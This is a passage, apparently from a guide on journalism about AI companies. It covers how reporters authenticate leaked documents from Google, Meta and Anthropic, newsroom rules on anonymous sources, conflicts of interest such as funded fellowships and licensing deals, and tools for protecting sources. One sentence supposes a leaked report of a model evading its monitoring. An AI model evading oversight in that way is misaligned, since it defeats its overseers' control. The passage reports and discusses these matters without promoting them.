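A document keeps details that a source may forget or leave out. For example, a reporter with the spreadsheet or presentation behind the $70 billion figure for OpenAI's revenue could probably have seen how somebody had counted partner sales. But the reporter has to establish that the document is genuine, and then what status it had inside the company. In the best-known AI cases, people have argued more about a document's status than its authenticity.

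### Testing a document

Suppose the engineer who said her company had cut a safety test also sends a screenshot from Slack, the workplace chat service, in which a manager tells the team to finish in a week. The reporter should start by asking how she got the screenshot. If she took it in her own account, she is the only person the reporter has to assess. If a colleague forwarded it, that person could have cropped or altered it without her knowing. An honest source can also pass on a document that somebody else planted.

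The reporter can then check names, dates and internal terms, such as whether a manager held the stated job on that date or whether a team uses that name for a test. A mistake can expose a forgery, but correct details are weaker evidence, because a former employee would get most of them right. Tone used to help more, since forgers often struggled to sound like the person they were imitating. A language model can now use an executive's published essays to produce a passable memo in the same style. Faking a Slack screenshot doesn't require AI, because anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot.

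Asking a second recipient for the text is a stronger check, provided that this person sends their own copy, or reads a sentence aloud, before seeing the first copy. If the texts match word for word, a forger would have had to fool or recruit both people. The check is practical for a message sent to 2,000 employees but much harder for one sent to three directors, where approaching a second person may expose the first. It fails if both copies come from the same forwarded file. Even separate copies may be of an early version that the company later abandoned.

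File data can show who created a document, when, and who edited it, but most of it is easy to alter. It can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it. Someone who exports a 2023 memo as a PDF today, for example, may give the file today's date. Reporters can sometimes check emails more reliably, because many companies' mail servers attach a cryptographic signature, called DKIM, to outgoing messages. The reporter checks the signature against a key that the company publishes. A valid signature means that the company's server sent the message and that nobody has changed the signed text since. It can't show who typed the message, and a screenshot has no signature to check.

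A reporter given a recording would ask for the whole call instead of a clip, and ask someone else who was on the call whether the recording matches what they remember. Recognising the speaker's voice proves little now that voice cloning is so good.

Reporters can often find out whether a leaked document is genuine by asking the company. Companies have little reason to accept responsibility for an embarrassing document they didn't write, so a confirmation is very good evidence that it is genuine. But asking also warns the company that somebody has the document, which gives it time to change any policy the document describes or look for the source.

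A selective excerpt can pass all of these tests and still mislead. A page proposing an idea may be authentic even though the next page records that management rejected it. A genuine draft may also never take effect. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* noted that Politico obtained a draft of an executive order on AI that President Trump had been due to sign until the plan fell through at the last minute.

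### One engineer's memo at Google

On 4 May 2023, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter and consulting firm that covers chips and AI, published the text of an internal Google memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) wrote in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that an anonymous person had shared the memo on a public server on Discord, a group chat service, and given permission to republish it. They said they had verified its authenticity but did not explain how.

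A moat in business is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. The memo's author thought Google and OpenAI were both losing theirs to open-source developers, who were doing things with $100 and a model of 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He wanted Google to publish some of its own smaller models.

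Most of the facts in the memo were public, including the release dates of about a dozen open models, so their accuracy was not evidence that the memo came from Google. Two names that the author mentioned without explanation, "ULM" and "Cerebra", were better evidence. A reporter could have asked a Google employee whether the company used them.

The memo's dates don't quite fit. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, named the author as Luke Sernau the day after SemiAnalysis published the memo, and reported that it had appeared within Google in early April. The main text fits that date, since Sernau says he is writing barely a month after early March. But the timeline at the end runs to 15 April. Sernau or someone else probably kept adding to it, as people do with shared documents, but tampering could produce the same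 small discrepancy, so a reporter would want to ask about it.

Neither Sernau nor Google's parent company responded to Daniel. The company came closest to confirming the memo's authenticity in July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge, "I think that memo was real." He added that he hadn't read it in detail and disagreed with its conclusions.

The memo was almost certainly genuine, but it was only one engineer's view. Patel and Ahmad said this plainly in their introduction, yet they put "Google" in front of the quotation in their headline. A Product Hunt user started a discussion titled *Google says they have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI* (Yash), although Google had not said this. Sernau was trying to persuade his colleagues to change course, which gave him a reason to describe the company's position as bleakly as he honestly could.

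### Meta's rules for chatbots

The internal Meta document that Reuters obtained in 2025 had much firmer standing because Meta confirmed it was authentic. Titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", it told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters story, as carried by Global News, Meta said it had removed the passages permitting chatbots to flirt with children after Reuters sent it questions earlier that month.

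A reporter should have a complete, dated copy of a leaked document before asking the company about it. If Reuters had held only a few notes, Meta could have edited the file and then truthfully said that its rules did not permit what the notes described.

Confirming that a document is authentic does not confirm every statement in it. Reuters, citing the document itself, reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta later described the passage on children as an error, according to a letter to the company from Senator Markey's office. Staff could have approved the passage by mistake, since people who approve more than 200 pages may not read all of them closely. Once approved, though, even a mistaken passage becomes a rule that contractors follow. The rules are strong evidence of what Meta told its staff to accept,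 but weaker evidence of how often its chatbots behaved that way.

The letter also contains a mistake that is common when people retell a leak. It says that Meta did not revise the guidelines until the Reuters report made them public. According to Reuters, Meta revised them after Reuters sent it questions, before the report was published.

### Amodei's messages to his staff

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes long, informal messages to his employees on Slack. In July 2025 WIRED obtained one in which he told them that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and expected people to call the company hypocritical. Anthropic would probably have left these misgivings out of a press release about the decision. Readers could reasonably treat the message as company policy, because Amodei was announcing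 a decision and giving his reasons.

Within a few hours on Friday 27 February 2026, Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products, the Secretary of War announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk (a label that restricts the use of its models in military contracts), and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. That day Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and its messaging "mendacious". The Information published the memo the following Wednesday.

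Authenticating the post would have been fairly easy with that many recipients, and Amodei acknowledged it a day later in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had leaked it or told anyone else to, and he apologised for its tone. He wrote that the post did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and that it was out of date after six days.

Anyone who regrets a leaked message has an interest in calling it hasty, but the dates support Amodei's account, since events did move quickly that week. He did not say which of his claims about OpenAI he had stopped believing. The memo is good evidence of what he thought that Friday evening, but not of what Anthropic would have said with more time to consider.

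The memo's wording changed as people repeated it. Peers, in *Anthropic CEO's Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, quoted the sentence that drew the most attention: "We haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)." Two days later, Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, described the memo as "calling Trump a petty dictator". Amodei's sentence invites the comparison, but it is mainly a jab at Altman and doesn't use the word "petty". The difference mattered because Anthropic was trying to negotiate with the White House.

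Albergotti also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute and that the memo encouraged officials to carry out their threat. Mills also reported that the memo had jeopardized negotiations. The leak can't have caused the original threat, because the Secretary of War had announced the designation before Amodei started writing. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, the same day the memo became public, so the leak had at most a few hours to influence the decision to send it. The leak may have done more to reduce the chances of getting the designation withdrawn.

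That same week, an internal memo by Altman about OpenAI's Pentagon deal appeared on social media. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that the company wanted to add an explicit ban on using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. Readers of the two memos saw Altman fixing a mistake and Amodei losing his temper. The difference may reflect the two men's characters, but executives also write internal messages more carefully when they expect outsiders to read them. A reporter judging how candid a leaked message is should ask who the writer thought would see it.

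### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that it said Anthropic had been quietly circulating in Congress, citing three people with knowledge of the effort. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed the story that evening, crediting Politico. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

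Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The bill would also override some state AI laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates found the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and that Anthropic conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would rewrite it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic, which had long presented itself as the safety-minded AI company, as on the defensive.

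Everyone agreed that the text was genuine, but they disagreed about what it was. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it "discussion language" that the company had shared with a small number of congressional offices, and said that it left out some of what Anthropic wanted. In December Amodei said that the text was something short of a formal bill, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车* (2026) reported that he also acknowledged that staff should not have packaged it as a seemingly complete bill and that the provisions on state laws were too broad.

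Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, did not accept the first version of this defence. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, and that lawmakers may treat the text as a template. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill a "discussion draft" but still judged the company by it.

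The critics have the stronger case. An unsent private note would have deserved more latitude, but Anthropic's staff had given this text to the people who write laws, and the company's spokesperson endorsed the policies on the day it became public. Anthropic described the document more modestly only after the criticism began. Amodei may well not have read it, which is relevant to his own views, but a congressional aide who received the draft in September had no way of knowing that. The revision also matters, because anyone who cites the October text as Anthropic's current position is now citing an outdated draft.

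### Forgeries and posts that nobody has checked

In November 2023, soon after Reuters reported on OpenAI's Q* project, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted what looked like part of an internal letter about an OpenAI system named QUALIA. According to the post, the system had found a way to break AES-192, a version of a widely used encryption standard. People shared the letter on Reddit and X as a leak, but no newsroom is known to have authenticated it. Nobody could question the poster, and no second recipient came forward with a copy. The letter was consistent with the Reuters report, but anyone who had read the report could have written the letter to match.

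The Google memo also began as an anonymous post on a chat server. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, shared it the day SemiAnalysis published it, but warned that its source was "vague". He thought it looked real, and that the analysis was worth reading even if it wasn't. That is reasonable for the technical argument, because a reader can check whether small open models had improved without knowing who wrote the memo. But the memo was news because somebody inside Google was said to believe this, and a forged memo would have been no evidence of that.

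The same day, The Next Platform, a technology news site, urged readers to read the memo before it disappeared. The advice was sensible because real leaks do sometimes vanish, but it also encourages people to copy and share a document before anyone has authenticated it, which helps forgers.

Forgery has not been the main problem in the AI leaks that major newsrooms have published. The Google, Meta and Anthropic documents all turned out to be genuine. Editors may be catching fakes and not writing about them, so this is weak evidence that few people submit them.

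### How much to publish

After authenticating a document, a newsroom can publish all of it, quote from it or describe it. SemiAnalysis printed Sernau's memo in full, except for formatting changes and the removal of links to internal pages. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) pointed its audience to the full text of Amodei's February memo. Reuters quoted passages from Meta's rules.

The best argument for full publication is that readers can check the reporter's account. Because Politico published the text of Anthropic's bill, critics could compare it with the rival bill within days, and Anthropic had to defend its wording instead of disputing Politico's summary. Anyone who doubts Albergotti's phrase about a petty dictator can check it against what Amodei wrote. Some documents are also useful beyond the story that made them public. Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept its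 chatbot rules confidential, but called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" of how people can expect these systems to behave.

Exact wording can matter even in a short quotation. Parents learned something from "romantic or sensual" that they would not have learned from "insufficiently strict." When Vox reproduced OpenAI's exit documents, readers could see for themselves which executives had signed them.

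The main argument against publishing a leaked document in full is the danger to the source. AIWI's catalogue includes a February 2026 case about a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had reportedly built for its security team. The team gave it news articles, and it compared them with internal messages and documents to work out who had access to the leaked information. Verbatim text makes that comparison easy. Companies can also put hidden marks in individual copies, which a photograph of the page would reproduce. Paraphrasing makes matching harder, though it won't help much if only four people knew the fact. Quoting a memo that went to 2,000 people reveals less about the source than paraphrasing one that went to five.

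Editors must decide separately whether to name other people in a leaked document. SemiAnalysis left out Sernau's name, and Fortune named him a day later without his comment. Knowing that the author was an engineer and not an executive helped readers judge the memo, but "a senior engineer" would have told them that without publicly tying him to an argument he had made to his colleagues. A chief executive who writes to the whole company has a weaker claim to privacy. Editors can usually leave out the names of junior staff who were only copied into a thread, since the story doesn't depend on them.

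A newsroom handling leaked technical details needs someone who understands them. If a leaked report describes how a model evaded the system monitoring it, the newsroom can report that this happened and whether the company fixed the problem, while leaving out steps that someone could copy. It can also show the omitted pages to an outside specialist who will say on the record, by name, whether the summary is fair. Reporters have no general duty to protect a company's competitive position, but a list of training settings would be very useful to a competitor and almost useless to other readers. Sernau's memo hardly raised this concern because nearly all its technical material came from outside Google.

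Full publication also doesn't ensure that people read the document. SemiAnalysis published Sernau's entire memo with a clear warning about whose opinion it was, and people still attributed it to Google. Most people who heard about Amodei's 1,600-word document probably heard only about a dozen words of it. Newsrooms can help by stating in the opening sentence who wrote the document, when, and who received it. "A draft that Anthropic's staff gave to a few congressional offices" would have been accurate in October and needed no correction after Amodei's explanation in December.

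## Newsroom rules on anonymity and reporters' own conflicts of interest

Editors mostly use their own judgement about how much of a leaked document to print, but many large newsrooms have written rules on unnamed sources. The Associated Press warns staff in its statement of standards that breaking the rules could lead to "disciplinary action, up to and including dismissal" (AP, 2024).

### What the rules require

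The Associated Press lets reporters use anonymous material only if it is information vital to the story, they have no other way to get it, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. Reuters' *Standards & Values* sets a lower bar, allowing unnamed sources when the information is of market or public interest and nobody will provide it on the record.

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a US association with a voluntary ethics code, adds a condition about the risk to the source. The code's 2014 wording, in SPJ's *Code* (2024), reserves anonymity for people who "may face danger, retribution or other harm" and have information that reporters can't get elsewhere. According to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026), 93% of voting members approved a revised code in October 2026, including changes on source transparency.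 The 2014 wording was in effect for nearly all the AI leaks so far.

The difference matters for stories about money. An investor who discloses OpenAI's revenue to a reporter easily meets the Reuters test, but under the SPJ's 2014 wording the reporter would also have to ask what the investor stood to lose.

The Associated Press routinely requires more than one independent source. Reuters will publish a story from a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases and with special authorisation. Its October 2026 story putting OpenAI's revenue near $50 billion cited one unnamed person, so the rule would have required someone senior to approve it.

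The New York Times tightened its rules in 2016. Its top editors must now approve stories based on anonymous sources, and Poynter (2016) reported that a department head or deputy must approve every other use. An editor also has to know who the source is before publication. At Reuters, the source's agreement is with the agency, not the reporter, and the reporter must name the source to a supervisor who has a legitimate editorial reason to ask. An engineer who expects only the reporter to know their name may therefore be wrong. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, a guide for broadcast journalists, advises reporters to explain this to sources.

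Newsrooms differ more on whether to publish opinions from unnamed sources. The Associated Press bars them. The Times wants "information", not "just spin or speculation", according to iMediaEthics' *New Anonymous Source Policy at New York Times to help protect 'Integrity'*. Poynter (2014) quoted a sentence from the SPJ's new code that came close to a ban, against granting anonymity "merely as license to criticize", but the code on the SPJ's website doesn't contain that sentence.

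Reuters forbids its reporters to quote a source saying one thing on the record and the opposite on background. This rule would limit how they could quote someone at Microsoft who publicly praised OpenAI but privately accused it of making promises it couldn't keep.

Readers should also learn something about the source. The Associated Press's stylebook, as quoted in News Literacy Matters' *How specifically can a source on background be identified?* (2019), tells reporters to explain why the source asked for anonymity and, where relevant, their motive for talking. According to Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources*, an older Times memo also asked reporters to tell readers how the source knew, for example whether they were at the meeting or had worked on the legislation. Reuters tells its reporters to be explicit about what they don't know, as they were when they wrote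 that they hadn't seen the letter about Q*.

Reuters has become slightly more comfortable with anonymity. An earlier handbook, Reuters (2015), called anonymous sources "the weakest sources" and said a named source was "always preferable". The later text says a named source is preferable "in most circumstances". The newer wording seems right for AI companies, where a named press officer may know much less about a failed test than the unnamed engineer who ran it.

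### Two stories under the rules

CNN gave a clear reason for anonymity in its story about a suicide involving ChatGPT. *Why Talk to Journalists* quotes the passage, in which a former OpenAI employee spoke anonymously "out of fear of retaliation". The fear was plausible, given OpenAI's history with former employees' equity. CNN could also have said roughly when the person left and what kind of work they did, to help readers judge how much the source knew.

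But the quotation was only an opinion about the race between AI companies, so the Associated Press's rule would have excluded it, however well CNN described the source. It probably also fails the SPJ's requirement that the information be unavailable elsewhere.

Tani (2025) handled anonymity less well in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, a Semafor article about a dispute over who pays for AI journalism. He quotes "one media executive" accusing OpenAI of "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Tani disclosed that the executive's outlet had worked with the organisation OpenAI was complaining about, which is the most important thing to know about the source. But he gave no reason for granting anonymity, even though the quotation attacks a company's motives. The quotation also added nothing, because the head of that organisation made much the same accusation by name in the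 article.

Elsewhere in the article, "one close media observer" remarks that Altman has become more combative in interviews. The Associated Press tells its journalists not to cite unnamed "analysts" for views they could easily get elsewhere, and this remark is a good example of why, since anyone can watch the interviews.

People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media also assured Tani that the outlets' own editors supervised the reporters in question, but they declined to discuss it on the record. The assurances were informative, but they made the sources' employers look good and nobody had to be publicly accountable for them, which is what journalists complain about when technology companies' press officers do the same.

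### The argument over anonymity

The main defence of anonymity is that informed people often won't talk without it. The News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* quotes a national security editor at the Times: "It's almost impossible to get people who know anything to talk." The editor was describing government officials, who can go to prison for leaking. AI employees have less to lose, but enough to keep many of them quiet. Without anonymity, the public would probably not have heard from xAI's annotation workers or from the people who described OpenAI's shortened safety tests.

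Farrow and Marantz found that some sources who insist on anonymity will agree to be named if a reporter keeps asking. iMediaEthics reported that a senior editor at the Times held back a story with "many anonymous quotations" until the reporters got sources on the record. Reporters therefore sometimes grant anonymity to save time, not only to protect frightened sources.

Critics object most to anonymity that protects people who attack rivals. *Why Talk to Journalists*, written by a journalist who covers AI, gives them some support by listing "slandering your enemies and competitors" among the ways sources try to steer public debate. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Anonymous Sources Policy* requires a senior editor's approval before the paper prints an unnamed competitor's opinion of someone. That rule is sensible for a newspaper that covers the AI industry, whose leading executives used to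 work together.

Critics also object to quoting press officers anonymously, because their companies can later disown what they said. The Associated Press tells reporters to push for the name and, if necessary, do without the information.

The SPJ's harm condition works well for denying anonymity to spokespeople, who risk nothing by repeating what their employer wants them to say, but less well for rivals. An Anthropic researcher who criticises OpenAI could reasonably fear losing the chance of a job there, since so few companies do this work, and so meet the condition. A ban on unnamed opinion is more useful in that case. The researcher could anonymously give a reporter a contract or describe a meeting, but couldn't call Altman a liar without being named.

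The Associated Press's ban on opinion from anonymous sources excludes some useful material in AI reporting, because many of the important disputes are about judgement. An anonymous source who ran a company's tests could say that the company tested the model for a week, but not that a week wasn't long enough, even though the second statement may be more valuable. A reporter following the rule would have to ask what the tester hadn't had time to check and report that, which usually makes for a better story.

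Written rules only help if editors enforce them. A critique in Common Dreams (2011) accused the Times and The Washington Post of routinely ignoring their rules on anonymous sources. The Times's policy told reporters not to use anonymity "to make an unremarkable comment appear portentous", but the critique found stories that used unnamed officials this way. In Poynter's *Romenesko Letters*, the journalism professor Adam Penenberg pointed out that the Post's ombudsman, whose job was to hold the paper to its standards, had used anonymous sources to help discredit a reporter.

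Margaret Sullivan, who handled readers' complaints as the Times's public editor, ran an occasional feature called "AnonyWatch" that flagged the worst examples of anonymous sourcing. Poynter credited her repeated urging for the 2016 rules. The Times abolished the position the following year.

### What readers make of unnamed sources

In 2013 Sullivan wrote that unnamed sources were among readers' biggest complaints, and that readers and journalists had "a major gap in understanding" about them. More recent surveys also suggest that readers want to know more about how reporters use anonymity, but the surveys don't measure how much anonymity lowers trust.

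The SPJ surveyed more than 700 people while revising its code. According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Should Current Events Affect America's Most Influential Journalism Ethics Code?* (2026), 68% of the members of the public who responded said they had seen unethical journalism in the past year, such as bias, inaccuracy and misleading headlines. They also wanted newsrooms to be more open about editorial decisions, particularly the use of anonymous sources. People who answer a survey on journalism ethics may well be more annoyed with journalists than everyone else, so the 68% probably shouldn't be applied to the whole public.

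An anonymous accusation often appears next to the company's "no comment". Reynolds Journalism Institute (2026) found that 39% of news consumers take the phrase to mean that the person or organisation is hiding something, 35% trust the official less and 20% trust the story less. A company that refuses to answer an unnamed employee therefore seems to damage its own credibility more than the reporter's, even if it has a good reason for silence.

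To measure the effect of anonymity itself, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the same story with a named source, an unnamed source, or an unnamed source and an explanation of why the source is anonymous. Comparing real stories can't isolate that effect, because anonymous sources tend to appear in stories that are already more contentious. People may also say they distrust unnamed sources in general but still believe a story that fits what they already think about OpenAI.

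### The Tarbell fellowships

Newsrooms ask sources about their interests, and companies have started asking about reporters' interests too. In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly made legal threats against nonprofit organisations that had criticised it. Tani reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself.

The reporter was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022 that places early-career journalists in newsrooms for several months or more and helps pay them. One of Tarbell's funders is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI and was mentioned in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

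Another funder is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), which manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its ties to Anthropic's leaders gave OpenAI a commercial reason to object as well as an ideological one.

Tarbell has also supported reporting at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times, and has placed fellows at The Information and Time, which has had four. Tani disclosed that Semafor itself had a fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of their work. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the newsletter that reported on AI companies' whistleblowing policies.

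Supporters of faster AI development told Tani that newsrooms were in effect accepting free labour and tilting their coverage towards one ideology. They had seen something similar in Washington. Politico reported in 2023 that a group "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in Senate Democrats' offices. OpenAI declined to comment on its complaint.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the center keeps "a strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output" and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, said the funder was not involved in coverage decisions.

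Nobody in the article gave an example of a funder changing a story, and OpenAI seems not to have disputed the facts in NBC's story. The organisations that received the threats could confirm them, regardless of who paid the reporter's salary. Tarbell's argument is stronger on that story, but NBC should still have told readers from the start that the Future of Life Institute, a subject of the story, was also a funder of the reporter's fellowship.

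The firewall doesn't answer the broader objection that funders can influence coverage without ever speaking to a reporter. When they pay for more journalists to cover AI companies, they get more stories about those companies, with more about risks than a newsroom would have produced with its own money. *Why Talk to Journalists* tells AI safety workers that anyone who likes Tarbell should like talking to reporters, because they can then "steer the discourse" towards the dangers that worry them. The piece was not written on Tarbell's behalf, but some of Tarbell's admirers clearly hope that better-informed journalists will take these risks more seriously.

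Tani pointed out in the center's favour that its fellows have written some stories that were positive about AI and others that criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. The positive stories are better evidence of independence, because a donor who worries about AI has no reason to mind criticism of either company. A fellow's critical story about the Future of Life Institute or Coefficient Giving would be stronger evidence than either.

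Tani thought that editors should be wary of outside funders with a point of view while trust in the media is so low. Reuters won't let staff enter their work for prizes from advocacy groups that appear to be trying to influence coverage, and a funded salary is a bigger conflict because it is worth more than most prizes. But newsrooms are short of money, and without a fellow they may have no AI reporter. A leading specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

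### OpenAI's payments to publishers

OpenAI's own money reaches many more newsrooms than Tarbell's does, because since 2023 the company has paid publishers to license their articles. The Associated Press signed a deal in July 2023. By the end of August 2024, OpenAI also had deals with the Financial Times, The Atlantic, Time, and the owners of Politico, Business Insider, The Wall Street Journal, Vox, The Verge, The New Yorker and WIRED. Axios signed one in January 2025. These outlets have published a large share of the important stories from insiders at AI companies.

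The Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years. At $50 million a year, that is about 0.5% of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion. Losing that money would be expensive, but it is too little to make the company dependent on OpenAI. A Tarbell fellow has less money at stake, but it may be most of their income.

The deals don't seem to have prevented critical coverage. Vox Media announced its agreement one week after Piper's second story about OpenAI's exit documents, so the two companies were presumably negotiating while she was reporting. The New Yorker's owner already had a deal when the magazine published its investigation of Altman. Axios published the flattering $70 billion revenue figure, but also the correction. It would be more worrying if an editor had decided not to pursue a story because of a deal, and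 outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Time and Vox Media have financial ties to both sides of the Tarbell dispute, since both have hosted Tarbell's fellows and signed deals with OpenAI. A reader who knows this still can't tell whether to adjust for it, or in which direction.

### The Times's lawsuit and a partner at Anthropic

The New York Times has the opposite conflict because it has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft since December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Both companies say the use was lawful. Times reporters don't share in any damages, but their employer would benefit if courts and the public thought badly of OpenAI. The Times routinely mentions the lawsuit in its articles about OpenAI.

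The Times was in a dispute with OpenAI and Microsoft before it began disclosing the conflict to readers. It said in its complaint that it had approached both companies in April 2023, seven months before it covered the board's attempt to remove Altman. Licensing talks raise the same problem, because publishers normally disclose a deal only after signing it, and they may most want to please OpenAI in the months just before.

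Reporters have personal ties as well. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, told readers in 2025 that his boyfriend had taken a job at Anthropic. He also hosts the podcast *Hard Fork* with Kevin Roose of the Times. When the two interviewed Altman on stage that June, Roose's newspaper was suing OpenAI and Newton's boyfriend worked for a competitor. They had told their audience about both. Altman brought up the lawsuit almost immediately, and Tani used the interview as an example of Altman's more combative style.

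Reuters has stricter rules. Staff must tell a manager about a romantic or family relationship with a source or someone they might cover, and they can't report on a company in which an immediate family member has a financial interest. A reporter whose spouse held Anthropic shares couldn't cover Anthropic. Reuters can give the story to someone else, but the writer of a technology newsletter can't easily do that, and would have to leave out one of the most important companies in the field or ask readers to trust the disclosure.

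Disclosure solves some problems. It prevents the unpleasant surprise that NBC's readers had, and it lets readers examine a story's evidence more carefully. It works best when it appears at the start and names the connection precisely. *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, names the journalism centre that supported it in its last sentence, which is honest, but readers who stop halfway won't see it.

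It also makes it easy for a company to change the subject. OpenAI could complain about NBC's reporter without addressing the reporter's findings. That is a reason for editors to check a conflicted reporter's work more thoroughly, but it doesn't justify hiding the conflict.

Disclosure helps least when the story depends on anonymous sources. Readers can check a Tarbell fellow's reporting on a court filing by reading the filing, but when the fellow quotes an unnamed person "familiar with the matter", they may know who funded the reporter and still not know whether the source works for a rival. An editor with no connection to either company could learn the source's name and decide whether the claim holds up, which is a better safeguard than more disclosure.

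## How reporters protect their sources

Newsrooms try to tell as few people as possible who a source is, because anyone who knows, including an editor, could give the name away. They also try to keep the name out of shared files and newsroom chats.

### First contact and documents

A source can be exposed before contacting a reporter. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, warns in its guide for sources that large employers commonly log what people do on work devices and networks. Even opening a newspaper's tips page on the office Wi-Fi may leave a record. A personal phone isn't safe either if the employer has required staff to install software on it. The foundation advises sources to use only devices and networks that their employer doesn't control.

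Most reporters message sources on Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the devices at each end can read them. Signal keeps only a user's phone number, sign-up date and the time they were last active. Sources can use a username to hide their number from the reporter, and can set messages to delete automatically.

Some newsrooms receive documents through SecureDrop, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains. The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser, which hides where web traffic comes from by sending it through a chain of other computers. They upload the files and get a random codename, which they use to return for replies. The newsroom doesn't learn who they are unless they choose to say. Under SecureDrop's instructions, sources should use their own computer on public Wi-Fi, and never a phone or a workplace network. Whoever runs a network can see that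 someone is using Tor, though not what they do in it, and using Tor would stand out in most offices.

*Guide to SecureDrop*, an older Columbia University study of ten organisations, found SecureDrop laborious to use, though people at nine of the ten said it was generally, if not consistently, valuable. It suits a source whose evidence is a document. If an engineer's evidence is her own account of running a shortened safety test, the reporter needs to know who she is.

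Files can also carry the name of the person who created them. Instead of the original file, the foundation suggests sending a screenshot, a photograph taken with a camera that isn't a smartphone, or just the information. All of these make the document harder to authenticate. A screenshot can also leave a trace on the employer's side. In a case against a US government contractor, investigators detected a screenshot he had taken and then printed, according to the foundation's *Five security lessons from the FBI's Washington Post raid* (2026).

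Newsrooms also have to protect themselves from files sent by strangers, which may contain malicious software. *You received a leak, now what?*, a newsroom training exercise by Pyrgiotis and Weber, pairs SecureDrop with Qubes, an operating system that keeps each task in a separate compartment. A malicious file opened in one compartment should be unable to reach the reporter's notes in another.

### What encryption does not cover

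Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones. It can't protect the message from someone who is holding one of them.

The contractor's case led the FBI to Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter. On 14 January 2026, agents searched her home and took six devices, including her phone, work computer, personal laptop and smart watch, according to RCFP's *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026). They made her unlock the work laptop with her fingerprint, as *Judge doesn't trust DOJ with search of devices* reported, and then photographed the conversations in its Signal app. They could not get into her iPhone, which was in Lockdown Mode, an Apple setting that limits many functions to make the phone harder to attack. A week later, a judge barred the government from searching the devices until the dispute over them was resolved.

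Natanson had more than 1,100 current and former government employees among her contacts. In a declaration summarised by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she said her sources had gone silent since the seizure. So the raid drove away sources who had nothing to do with the contractor.

In another case, the FBI recovered Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app was deleted, because the phone had kept copies of the notifications shown on its lock screen. Martin Shelton, who works on digital security at the foundation, advised people to stop Signal from showing message content in notifications. Apple fixed the problem in April 2026, according to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*, but a source who hasn't updated their phone may still have it.

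AI companies can't send agents to a reporter's home, but they can ask employees to hand over their phones, and OpenAI has reportedly asked to see Signal chats. Even a phone with no messages on it may contain a reporter's number. Disappearing messages help if the source turns them on at the start, but either side can still take a screenshot, and the reporter loses the record of what the source said and on what terms. The reporter can keep separate notes without the source's name, but these would be weaker evidence if the company later disputed the story.

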